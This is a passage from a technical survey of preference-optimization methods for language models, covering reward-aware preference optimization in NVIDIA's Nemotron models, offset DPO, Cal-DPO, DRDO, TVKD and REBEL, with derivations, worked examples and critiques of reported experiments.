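This is serious evidence against reward distillation, since the scores were perfect and still added nothing. But every label was correct too, because the judge's scores had picked the preferred response in each pair. Human labels contain mistakes and near-ties, where DPO's infinite target does more damage. With human labels, though, no exact scores exist, so a developer has to learn them from the same labels. When Sun and colleagues did that, online RPO lost most of its gain.

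The tuning may also have hidden a difference. The 8-billion-parameter policy beat its starting point about 70 percent of the time with an average score only 0.2 higher, so score gaps of a few tenths of a point were probably typical. Sun and colleagues searched for $\eta$ between 1 and 100 in the offline KL runs but don't report which value they selected. A gap of 0.2 gives a target win probability of 55 percent at $\eta=1$ and 88 percent at $\eta=10$, and at $\eta=100$ the target is effectively a hard label. If the search selected large values, the KL runs were nearly DPO runs.

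Sun and colleagues don't explain why the squared form did worse. The most likely reason is its gradient. At the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally, while the squared loss weights each pair in proportion to its score gap, so a few pairs with very large gaps account for much of the gradient. The image experiments by Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. Squared error did better than DPO there, and its targets were win rates, which can't differ by more than 1.

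Using four responses instead of two made little difference. At 8 billion parameters, the KL form's average score rose from 5.496 to 5.525, slightly more than chance would explain given the intervals, but its score on AlpacaEval fell from 5.623 to 5.618. The squared form's win rate rose 4 points at 70 billion parameters and fell 3 points at 8 billion.

Online training beat offline training with the same loss in all four comparisons, even though the 70-billion-parameter runs had seen only 13 percent of the prompts. At 70 billion parameters, the KL form gained more from online training than RLOO did, with a win rate of 85.7 percent to RLOO's 78.5. Its score rose faster while its KL divergence from the reference policy rose more slowly, and all of its runs were stable, whereas several RLOO runs crashed. At 8 billion the gap was much smaller, and each method's average AlpacaEval score fell within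 the other's interval. RLOO at 70 billion also scored no higher than offline DPO (5.796 against 5.805), so online training alone didn't guarantee an advantage over labels.

Repeating the whole procedure helped more than any choice of offline loss. In each round, Sun and colleagues started from the latest policy and also used it as the reference, much as REBEL does. For offline training, they also generated new responses from that policy and scored them, using 100,000 new prompts in the second round and a mix of new and old prompts in the third.

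| Round | 8B offline DPO, win rate (%) | 70B offline RPO with KL, win rate (%) | 70B online RPO with KL, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 90.3 | 90.1 |

DPO gained 15 points over the two extra rounds and offline RPO gained 14, so fresh samples helped whether or not the loss used the size of the scores. By the third round, offline RPO had caught up with online RPO in win rate, although online RPO still had a higher average score (6.056 versus 5.981).

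Because the proxy reward and the gold reward are the same in these runs, none of them can show overoptimization.

### Later models

NVIDIA continued to use RPO in 2025. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with offline RPO first on general prompts, then on precise instructions, and finally on pairs the model had generated itself. Larger reward scales gave better benchmark scores in the last round. In smaller trials beforehand, NVIDIA had found only marginal differences between several rounds of offline RPO and several of DPO. The best Transformer model came from three rounds of RPO, and the best model with a hybrid architecture came from two rounds of DPO. These small differences agree with the ablation, which used a single judge's scores instead of real benchmarks.

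The largest reported gain comes from *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), where two rounds of online RPO raised a 49-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat prompts, from 69.1 to 88.1. Scores also rose on every other benchmark in the evaluation except IFEval. Each round ran for 500 steps with $\beta=0.00001$ and $\eta=3$.

With these settings, training does very little margin matching. A score margin of 1 gives a target of 3, which the policy could reach only by changing the log-odds between the two responses by 300,000 nats. Even a large change of 100 nats would bring $a$ to just 0.001. The gradient would therefore stay at about −0.45 throughout training with the KL distance, and at −3 with squared error. The reward model's margin sets the size of each pair's gradient, and the policy never comes near the target, where the gradient would be zero. The short runs and low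 learning rate must have kept this model close to its reference policy, since a penalty that small does almost nothing.

In the same family of models, NVIDIA used two rounds of offline RPO with $\beta=0.03$ for the smallest model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also compares several responses to each prompt, for the largest. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes repeated DPO for tool use and GRPO against a reward model for chat. By 2026 the emphasis had moved further toward reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then on software engineering, then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from several specialized teacher models, using the student's own samples. The name RLHF doesn't entirely rule out RPO, because *Llama-Nemotron* also used it for its online RPO runs. Elsewhere, RPO has become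 a baseline for newer methods, including *MaPPO* (2025), which uses the score gap to set how strongly the rejected response counts in the loss.

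## Adding reward scores to a loss trained on preference labels

Reward-aware preference optimization ignores the preference label once a reward model has scored a pair, so training favors the worse response if the reward model scores it higher. Several other methods keep the label and use the scores to adjust the loss. This makes most sense when people supply the labels, because the labels can correct some of the reward model's mistakes. How well they do so depends on where the scores enter the loss.

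### A larger margin for a larger score gap

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed the simplest combination in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024). They subtract an offset $\tau$ from the implicit margin inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m_\pi-\tau),\qquad \tau=\alpha\,f(\Delta r).$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred one's, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. When $\alpha$ is zero, the loss is ordinary DPO. The scores can come from a reward model, a classifier or human ratings.

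This loss doesn't cap the implicit margin. Even if the offset is set to the score margin, the loss still pushes the implicit margin up once it reaches the score margin. The weight at that point is 0.5, the same weight DPO gives a pair at the start of training. Reward distillation would stop pushing at that margin. Fisch and colleagues' result about DPO's minima also carries over, because subtracting a finite offset from an infinite margin leaves it infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes offset DPO and SimPO as one loss and calls the offset a target margin, but the loss keeps falling after the margin passes the target.

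In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and used the logarithm for $f$. The loss then simplifies to

$$\log\left(1+\Delta r\,e^{-m_\pi}\right).$$

For large implicit margins this is approximately $\Delta r\,e^{-m_\pi}$, which is DPO's loss multiplied by the score gap. The offset is positive only when the gap is above 1. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.67, a pair with a gap of 1 gets DPO's 0.5, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 gets 0.09.

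In their sentiment task, the scores probably helped more by giving less weight to near-ties than by requiring large margins. The classifier gave negative movie reviews scores between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. The offset was therefore at most 0.69, and it was $-0.69$ or lower for any two reviews with the same sentiment.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on this task with 14 values of $\beta$ and sampled each model with two random seeds. They compared methods by the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beat on both average reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, every result on the front came from offset DPO, and with 7,500 pairs two-thirds did. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely changed the toxicity, while offset DPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000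 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as offset DPO.

The evidence from summarization is weaker. Amini and colleagues took offsets from human ratings on a seven-point scale and had GPT-4 compare the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures. Offset DPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of the comparisons. With 100 posts, chance can easily move each figure by 5 points, so only the 62 stands out.

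The sentiment and toxicity experiments used the same kind of classifier score for training and evaluation, so they couldn't have detected a policy that exploited the classifier. They do show that the choice of $f$ matters. With the logarithm, policies reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the raw score gap as the offset, they needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. The raw gap is never negative, so it always pushes harder than DPO.

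Amini and colleagues also labelled the pairs by their scores, so the labels and scores never disagreed. They will often disagree for a developer who combines human labels with a learned reward model. Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models ranked the wrong response first in about 23 percent of held-out pairs. The gap is negative in such cases, so its logarithm is undefined, but the raw gap still works as an offset and limits the effect of the wrong score. In the three-response example where the reward model wrongly gave A the highest score, correct human labels would still rank C above B and B above A. The offsets would be $-1$ for C over A and $-2$ for B over A, so the starting weights would fall from 0.5 to 0.27 and 0.12 respectively. Training would still lower A's probability, only more slowly, whereas reward distillation raised it to 0.81.

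*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets the size of the learning signal for each pair without using reward scores. Its training data records which of two preferences is stronger, and the weaker pair's current margin serves as the offset for the stronger pair. The method blocks gradients through that offset, so training can't lower the loss by shrinking the weaker margin. This avoids having to scale reward scores but requires a new kind of annotation.

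*Margin Adaptive DPO* trains a reward model and uses its margins to weight each pair's DPO loss. Hard pairs, those with small margins, get more weight and easy pairs get less. This is nearly the opposite of offset DPO, where a large score gap strengthens the signal. The rationale is that DPO overfits easy pairs and learns too little from informative ones. But hard pairs are also more likely to be mislabeled, so the extra weight may amplify noise. The paper proves that the method is robust to errors in the reward model's estimates and tests it on summarization with human preference data.

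### Tying each response to its own score

The methods so far adjust the margin between two responses, and the probabilities of both can fall while the margin grows. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, tried to prevent this by giving each response its own target. Write $u$ for the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a response. Their loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)+\left(u_w-\frac{r_w}{\beta}\right)^2+\left(u_l-\frac{r_l}{\beta}\right)^2 .$$

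The first term is DPO's loss without $\beta$, and the squared terms are the calibration loss. Unlike offset DPO, this loss caps the margin, because the squared terms grow faster than the DPO term falls.

Xiao and colleagues' calibration targets are wrong, though, because they leave out $\log Z$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has $u=r/\beta-\log Z$, and their own formula for the implicit reward includes $\log Z$. In the three-response example with correct scores and $\beta=1$, $\log Z$ is 1.03. The targets of 0, 1 and 2 would require probabilities that add up to 2.79, so no policy can meet them.

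Xiao and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the loss that averages over the reference policy's responses. The last column below comes from minimizing that version.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal $u$ | Cal-DPO's target for $u$ | Optimal policy | Policy with the lowest Cal-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1.03 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.282 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.03 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.321 |
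| C | 0.2 | 0.97 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.397 |

The expected true reward is 0.70 before training, 1.35 under the optimal policy and 1.11 under Cal-DPO's policy. Subtracting 1.03 from each target would make Cal-DPO's policy optimal. Adding 10 to every score would not change the optimal policy, but it would leave Cal-DPO's policy close to the reference, with an expected true reward of only 0.78. This sensitivity is a problem because the constant in a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

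Xiao and colleagues prove that their loss is an upper bound on the KL-penalized objective, up to terms that don't depend on the policy. They conclude that DPO, RLHF and Cal-DPO all reach the same optimal policy given enough data and a large enough model. The bound holds in the example, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The optimal policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, but its Cal-DPO loss is 0.73, and a different policy has the minimum loss of 0.49.

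The preference label does little to counteract a faulty reward score. Suppose people prefer B to A, but the reward model gives A a score of 3. At the start of training, the DPO term pushes A's log ratio down with a gradient of 0.5, while the calibration term pushes it up with a gradient of 6.

Most of these problems don't apply to the version Xiao and colleagues recommend for data that has only preference labels, because it uses no reward model. It sets the preferred response's reward to 1/2 and the dispreferred response's to $-1/2$, which gives targets of $1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$. The calibration loss can then be rewritten as

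$$\frac{1}{2}\left(u_w-u_l-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)^2+\frac{1}{2}\left(u_w+u_l\right)^2 .$$

The first part is IPO's squared error with a target implicit margin of 1. The second part, which is new, penalizes any change in the sum of the two log ratios, so lowering both probabilities incurs a penalty. This addresses the gap in IPO that *Preference as Reward* identified, but every pair again has the same target.

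The missing $\log Z$ still matters somewhat. If preferred responses make up half of the reference policy's output, the trained policy can at most double their total probability, so their average log ratio can't exceed 0.69. The target exceeds 0.69 whenever $\beta$ is below 0.72, and Xiao and colleagues found that small values of $\beta$ usually worked better. A policy can probably meet such targets on particular training responses, because each has a tiny probability, but not on preferred responses in general.

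The experiments bear out the concern about falling probabilities. Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tracked the log ratios. With DPO, the preferred responses' log ratio fell below zero while the margin kept growing, so training was making good responses less likely than they had been at the start. With Cal-DPO, it stayed positive and kept rising. They saw the same pattern on summaries of Reddit posts. They also tested the UltraFeedback models on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, with these accuracies in percent:

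| Method | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (competition math) | IFEval (instructions) | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 61.3 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 60.8 |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 55.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 2.4 | 21.7 | 63.2 |

DPO lost 6 points on GSM8K, while Cal-DPO gained 7. The preferred response to a math problem is usually the correct one, so a method that makes preferred responses less likely would be expected to lower accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also report a 12.5 percent relative gain on MATH over the best baseline, but that is 0.27 points, and the models solve about one problem in fifty.

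GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred ones 59.4 percent of the time in summarization and 64.6 percent in dialogue, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 percent for DPO. Adding the calibration loss to IPO and SLiC improved both on the dialogue data. Since IPO already has a finite target margin, its improvement suggests that much of the benefit comes from anchoring the individual probabilities.

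Later work has mostly used this anchoring idea without the reward model. *C2-DPO* points out that a loss from another group is Cal-DPO without the DPO term. It also describes DPOP, which adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, DPOP was within a point of Cal-DPO on summaries but almost 7 points behind on dialogue. *BPO* (2025) replaces the margin with a balanced one that depends on which response's reward has moved less in the intended direction. If the preferred response's reward has risen less than the dispreferred one's has fallen, training concentrates on raising the preferred response's reward.

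*Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design* (2026) uses Cal-DPO outside language, to train a model that designs antibodies. It keeps the targets of plus and minus $1/(2\beta)$ but adds a weight on the calibration term, although Xiao and colleagues had presented the absence of extra hyperparameters as an advantage of the method.

### Teaching the policy to predict rewards

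Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO) uses the scores to train a separate output of the policy network. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, first train a reward model, which they call the oracle. They then add a linear layer to the policy that predicts a reward $\hat r$ for each response, and minimize

$$\big(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r\big)^2-\alpha\,(1-p_w)^\gamma\,\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l\mid x)},\qquad p_w=\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

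The first term matches the predicted reward margin $\Delta\hat r$ to the oracle's. It resembles reward distillation but doesn't include the policy's probabilities, so the scores can affect the responses only indirectly, by changing the internal layers that the reward output shares with the rest of the network.

The second term uses the label to raise the preferred response's probability and lower the other's. It needs no reference policy, so it has no KL penalty. The factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ comes from focal loss, an image recognition method that gives less weight to examples a network already handles well. With $\gamma=2$, the factor is 0.25 when the policy assigns the two responses equal probability and 0.01 when $p_w$ is 0.9.

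Nath and colleagues designed DRDO for pairs on which people are nearly evenly split. They found that about 17 percent of UltraFeedback's pairs have equal scores, and argue that DPO learns too little from such pairs because it assigns both responses the same reward. But under Bradley-Terry, equal rewards are correct when people are evenly split. Their better argument is that real preferences can be inconsistent. If people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ nine times out of ten and $y_3$ to $y_1$ two times out of three, but are evenly split between $y_2$ and $y_3$, no set of rewards can reproduce all three rates. The rewards a model learns then depend on which pairs appear most often in the data.

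The focal factor may not solve this problem, because $p_w$ measures the policy's current probabilities, not how strongly people prefer the response. It also compares whole responses without normalizing for length. If the preferred response is ten tokens longer and each extra token lowers the log-probability by about one nat, $p_w$ is about 0.00005 and the factor is close to 1, regardless of whether the annotators were certain or guessing. The denominator $1-\pi(y_l\mid x)$ is also almost exactly 1 for any response longer than a few tokens, so the term mostly raises the preferred response's likelihood.

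To test DRDO on uncertain labels, Nath and colleagues split a dataset of Reddit summaries into two groups of about 10,000 pairs, one with high annotator confidence and very different summaries, and the other with low confidence and similar summaries. They trained Phi-3 Mini on each group and on all the data, then had GPT-4o compare summaries of 1,000 news articles. They compared DRDO with DPO and e-DPO, Fisch and colleagues' version of reward distillation that uses several reward models.

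| Training pairs | DRDO's win rate against DPO (%) | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| High confidence, different summaries | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Low confidence, similar summaries | 79.8 | 79.0 |

DRDO won about 80 percent of comparisons in every case. Its advantage was no larger on the low-confidence pairs, which suggests the advantage didn't come from handling uncertain labels better.

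The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Human-written summaries won 58.5 percent of comparisons against DPO's summaries and 52.8 percent against DRDO's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that DRDO should beat DPO in about 56 percent of direct comparisons, far below the 80 percent observed. GPT-4o's preferences may not follow Bradley-Terry, but the direct comparisons probably overstate the difference in quality. On AlpacaEval, with models trained on UltraFeedback, DRDO won about 62 percent of comparisons against each of the other two methods.

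DRDO's wins on UltraFeedback itself are weaker evidence because the oracle also judged the comparisons. Averaged over the baselines, DRDO won 76 percent of comparisons with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 74 percent with a 2.7-billion-parameter policy. These results show that the policies' responses scored higher with the oracle, but not whether the policies overoptimized for its scores.

An ablation with 40 news articles gives the best evidence about what the scores do. The full method won 85 percent of comparisons against a version without the reward term and 90 percent against a version without the label term. The second result is unsurprising because, without the label term, the loss doesn't specify which response the policy should give. The first suggests that learning to predict rewards improved the policy through the shared layers, although 40 prompts is a small sample. Nath and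 colleagues did not test whether a wrong score harms the policy, but any harm is probably limited because the scores never set a target for the policy's probabilities.

### Using a teacher model's value as the score

Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD) trains a small model with help from a larger teacher model already trained with DPO. In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) compute scores without an explicit reward model, using the teacher's logits, the raw numbers that a language model turns into probabilities for the next token.

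In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far, $s$. An earlier analysis of DPO treats the logits $Q(s,a)$ of a DPO-trained model as estimates of the future reward from choosing token $a$. The value is then

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Kwon and colleagues compute how much each token of a response changes this value, multiply the changes by a strength $\alpha$, and subtract them from the policy's implicit reward inside the DPO loss. The changes add up to the value at the end of the response minus the value at the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so its value cancels, and the loss for a pair is

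$$-\log\sigma\Big(m_\pi-\alpha\big[V(s^w_{\text{end}})-V(s^l_{\text{end}})\big]\Big).$$

This is offset DPO with the difference between the teacher's final values as the score gap. The loss includes none of the token-by-token detail, and as in offset DPO, the margin has no cap.

Kwon and colleagues claim that the added term leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged. They rely on a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. Under this theorem, adding rewards of the form $V(s')-V(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state, doesn't change the best policy. For tasks that end, however, this holds only if $V$ is the same for all final states. In text generation the final state contains the whole response, so $V$ can differ between responses. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2 and final values of 3 and 0, their totals with $\alpha=1$ are 4 and 2, so the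 first response replaces the second as the best. If the final values were all equal, the term would drop out of the loss and leave ordinary DPO, so the teacher can't contribute information without changing the optimal policy.

The final value is also a questionable score. Adding 5 to every logit at a position raises $V$ by 5 but leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged, so the teacher's own DPO training does not determine the level of $V$. Kwon and colleagues report that the shaping term identified the preferred response in 25.8 percent of pairs, compared with 19.6 percent for the log-probability. They present this as evidence of accuracy, but guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. If the figure means what it appears to mean, the teacher's value is lower for the preferred response in most pairs, and the offset usually weakens the training signal.

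The method still did better than its rivals in their experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, trained on two preference datasets, MT-Bench scores were as follows:

| Model | DPO-MIX-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| Student with DPO | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| Student matching the teacher's margins by squared error | 3.61 | 3.58 |
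| Student with TVKD | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| DPO-trained teacher | 5.74 | 5.63 |

The gain over DPO closes 11 to 13 percent of the gap between the DPO student and its teacher. The method in the third row, a form of reward distillation that copies the teacher's implicit margins, did worse than DPO alone. This result isn't a fair test of distillation from an explicit reward model, whose scores generalized better than implicit ones in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

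TVKD's results depend on the quality of the teacher. On HelpSteer2, it scored 3.73 with a teacher trained only on example answers, slightly below ordinary DPO, and 3.96 with a publicly released instruction-tuned teacher. Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing the value with a cruder measure of confidence, the difference between the probabilities of the teacher's two most likely next tokens, and scored 3.90 on DPO-MIX-7K. Part of the gain may therefore come from having some sensible offset for each pair, whatever its source.

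### What each method takes from the reward model

An inaccurate reward score does more harm when it sets a target for the policy's probabilities than when it only changes the size of an update whose direction comes from the preference label.

| Method | What it takes from the reward model | What the scores do | What limits the implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation and RPO | Score margin for each pair | Set the target margin and replace the label | The target |
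| Offset DPO | Score margin, or a gap in human ratings | Shift the DPO loss | Nothing |
| *Margin Adaptive DPO* | Score margin | Weight the DPO loss | Nothing in the weight itself |
| Cal-DPO with scores | Score of each response, including its arbitrary constant | Set a target for each response's log ratio | The squared penalty |
| Cal-DPO with labels | Nothing | None, since the targets are $\pm1/(2\beta)$ | The squared penalty |
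| DRDO | Score margin | Train a separate reward output | Nothing, though the push fades as $p_w$ nears 1 |
| TVKD | Nothing; uses a DPO-trained teacher's final values | Shift the DPO loss | Nothing |

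## Repeating the regression on the model's own samples

Offline training uses a fixed set of scored responses, which resemble the policy's output less and less as the policy moves away from the reference policy. After each update, REBEL (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) makes the latest policy the new reference policy, samples new responses from it, and repeats the regression on them. This improves coverage but lets the policy move further toward whatever the reward model overrates.

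### The algorithm

Training starts from a policy $\pi_0$, usually a model that has learned from example answers. Round $t$ has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts. For each one, sample a response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and a response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$.
2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Keep a frozen copy of $\pi_t$ and train the policy to minimize the average of
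$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2 .$$
4. Call the result $\pi_{t+1}$ and start again with new prompts.

REBEL's loss is the margin regression with $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The base distribution can be a fixed set of responses, such as human-written answers, or the current policy, which Gao, Chang and colleagues used in most experiments. PPO keeps four networks in memory, including one that predicts the scores of the policy's responses. REBEL doesn't need that network or PPO's rule for clipping large changes in probability.

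Here $\beta$ penalizes only the distance from the latest policy. In most of their language experiments, Gao, Chang and colleagues also subtracted $\gamma\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ from each score, with $\gamma=0.05$, to keep the policy near its starting point.

### An exact round is a mirror descent step

If the policy fits the margin of every possible pair, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

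This is a step of mirror descent, an optimization method that limits each step by a chosen measure of distance, in this case the KL divergence. Repeating it $T$ times multiplies the exponents together:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So $T$ exact rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta/T$. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly gave response A the highest score, and the reference policy produced A 1 percent of the time. Four rounds at $\beta=1$ take the true reward from 1.39 to 1.58, 1.59, 1.32 and 0.85, while the average reward model score rises every round. A strong penalty in each round therefore spreads overoptimization over more rounds but doesn't prevent it.

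With the extra penalty $\gamma$, exact rounds converge to the policy proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\gamma}$, provided that $\gamma$ is less than $2\beta$. The value of $\beta$ affects how fast the policy converges but not where it ends up. At $\gamma=0.05$ and $\beta=1$, each round covers 5 percent of the remaining distance, and the odds of a response over one that scores a point lower eventually grow by a factor of $e^{20}$. If $\gamma$ is zero, the policy never stops moving toward the highest-scoring responses.

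### One Gauss-Newton step is the natural policy gradient

A real network can't set every probability independently. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ at the current parameters and $\delta$ the change in the parameters. For small changes, the log ratio of a response is approximately $g(y)\cdot\delta$, and the loss becomes ordinary linear least squares:

$$\big(\beta\,[g(y)-g(y')]\cdot\delta-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\big)^2 .$$

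Solving this approximate problem exactly is one Gauss-Newton step. When both responses come from the current policy, the average of $g$ is zero, so the products that mix $y$ with $y'$ vanish on average. What remains is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[g(y)\,r(x,y)\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[g(y)\,g(y)^{\top}\big].$$

The average on the right is the REINFORCE gradient. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. The product is the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001. It measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters.

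The difference between the REINFORCE gradient and the natural gradient matters for rare responses. Suppose a policy has two possible responses and one parameter, the log-odds of the better response. The better response has probability 0.01 and score 1, and the other has score 0. The REINFORCE gradient is 0.0099, so a step with a learning rate of 1 hardly changes the policy. $F$ is also 0.0099, so at $\beta=1$ a natural gradient step raises the log-odds by 1 and the probability to 0.027.

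$F$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so computing it for a language model is impractical. REBEL instead takes ordinary gradient steps on the regression loss, making four passes over each batch in the summarization experiments. At the first step the log ratios are zero, so the gradient is proportional to that of RLOO with two samples. Later steps differ because the remaining error shrinks as the policy approaches its targets. Gao, Chang and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage over RLOO to the Fisher matrix, but that explanation applies only to the extent that a few gradient steps nearly solve the least-squares problem.

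### What the regret bound guarantees

Regret is the amount by which a policy's average score falls short of a comparison policy's. Theorem 1 of Gao, Chang and colleagues states that, after $T$ rounds with a suitable $\beta$, at least one of the policies trained along the way, $\hat\pi$, satisfies for every comparison policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}\right),\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

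The first term shrinks with more rounds. In the second, $\varepsilon$ bounds the average squared error of each round's regression on responses like those it trained on. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base distribution. If the comparison policy gives a certain answer half the time and the base distribution gives it once in 1,000 responses, $C$ is at least 500. The regression can then have a small average error and still be badly wrong about that answer, because the answer hardly affects the average. If the base distribution never gives the answer, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

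The exact constants show how loose the bound is. The proof assumes that $\pi_0$ gives every possible response the same probability, and the first term after $T$ rounds is $2A\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|/T}$, where $A$ limits how far a fitted score can be from the policy's average and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. For a 53-token summary and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 573, so with $A=1$, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 230,000 rounds. A language model starts much closer to $\pi^*$ than a uniform distribution does. An earlier line of the proof uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$ instead of $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$, and if that divergence were 10 nats, 4,000 rounds would be enough.

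In the theorem, $r$ is the reward model's score, so the bound guarantees a high score but not a good response. Gao, Chang and colleagues also plot the regression error over the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The error stayed fairly low, given that most scores fell between −10 and 10. This supports the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small, but the error measures only how closely the policy matches the reward model.

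### Summarization results

Gao, Chang and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The DPO baseline trained on a fixed dataset of human preference labels. The iterative DPO baseline followed REBEL's procedure, with new samples and an updated reference each round, but used only which of the two samples scored higher. The table gives averages over three runs, with KL divergence measured from the starting policy.

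| Method | 1.4B win rate (%) | 1.4B score | 1.4B KL | 2.8B win rate (%) | 2.8B score | 2.8B KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 24.9 | −0.51 | – | 28.2 | −0.38 | – |
| DPO | 42.7 | 0.10 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 1.73 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 1.74 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 1.84 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO and REBEL have almost the same reward model score, 2.40 and 2.44, but GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to the human ones 70.2 percent of the time and DPO's only 53.7 percent. DPO's KL divergence was more than twice REBEL's. DPO moved a lot of probability to summaries that scored about as high as REBEL's but that GPT-4 preferred much less often.

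Iterative DPO helps separate the effects of fresh samples and graded scores. At 2.8 billion parameters, fresh samples added 9.4 points to DPO's win rate and halved its KL divergence, and using the size of the margins added another 7.1 points. At 1.4 billion, the gains were 4.5 and 7.9 points. The first comparison isn't clean, because DPO used human labels and iterative DPO used the reward model's. There is a smaller doubt about the second, because the printed loss for iterative DPO multiplies the logarithm by the sign of the score gap, when it should multiply the margin inside the logarithm. If the code has the same error, it probably weakened iterative DPO only slightly, since the two versions have the same gradient when margins are near zero.

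The advantage over reinforcement learning disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters, where REBEL won 78.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 77.9 percent for RLOO with four samples and 77.6 percent for PPO. Gao, Chang and colleagues took the RLOO and PPO figures from other papers. A win rate measured on 600 posts can also vary by nearly 2 points by chance.

They also varied the penalty for the 2.8-billion-parameter model:

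| $\beta$ | Win rate (%) | Reward model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 55.5 | 1.37 | 10.4 |
| 1.4 | 59.9 | 1.60 | 14.2 |
| 1.0 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 1.76 | 16.9 |

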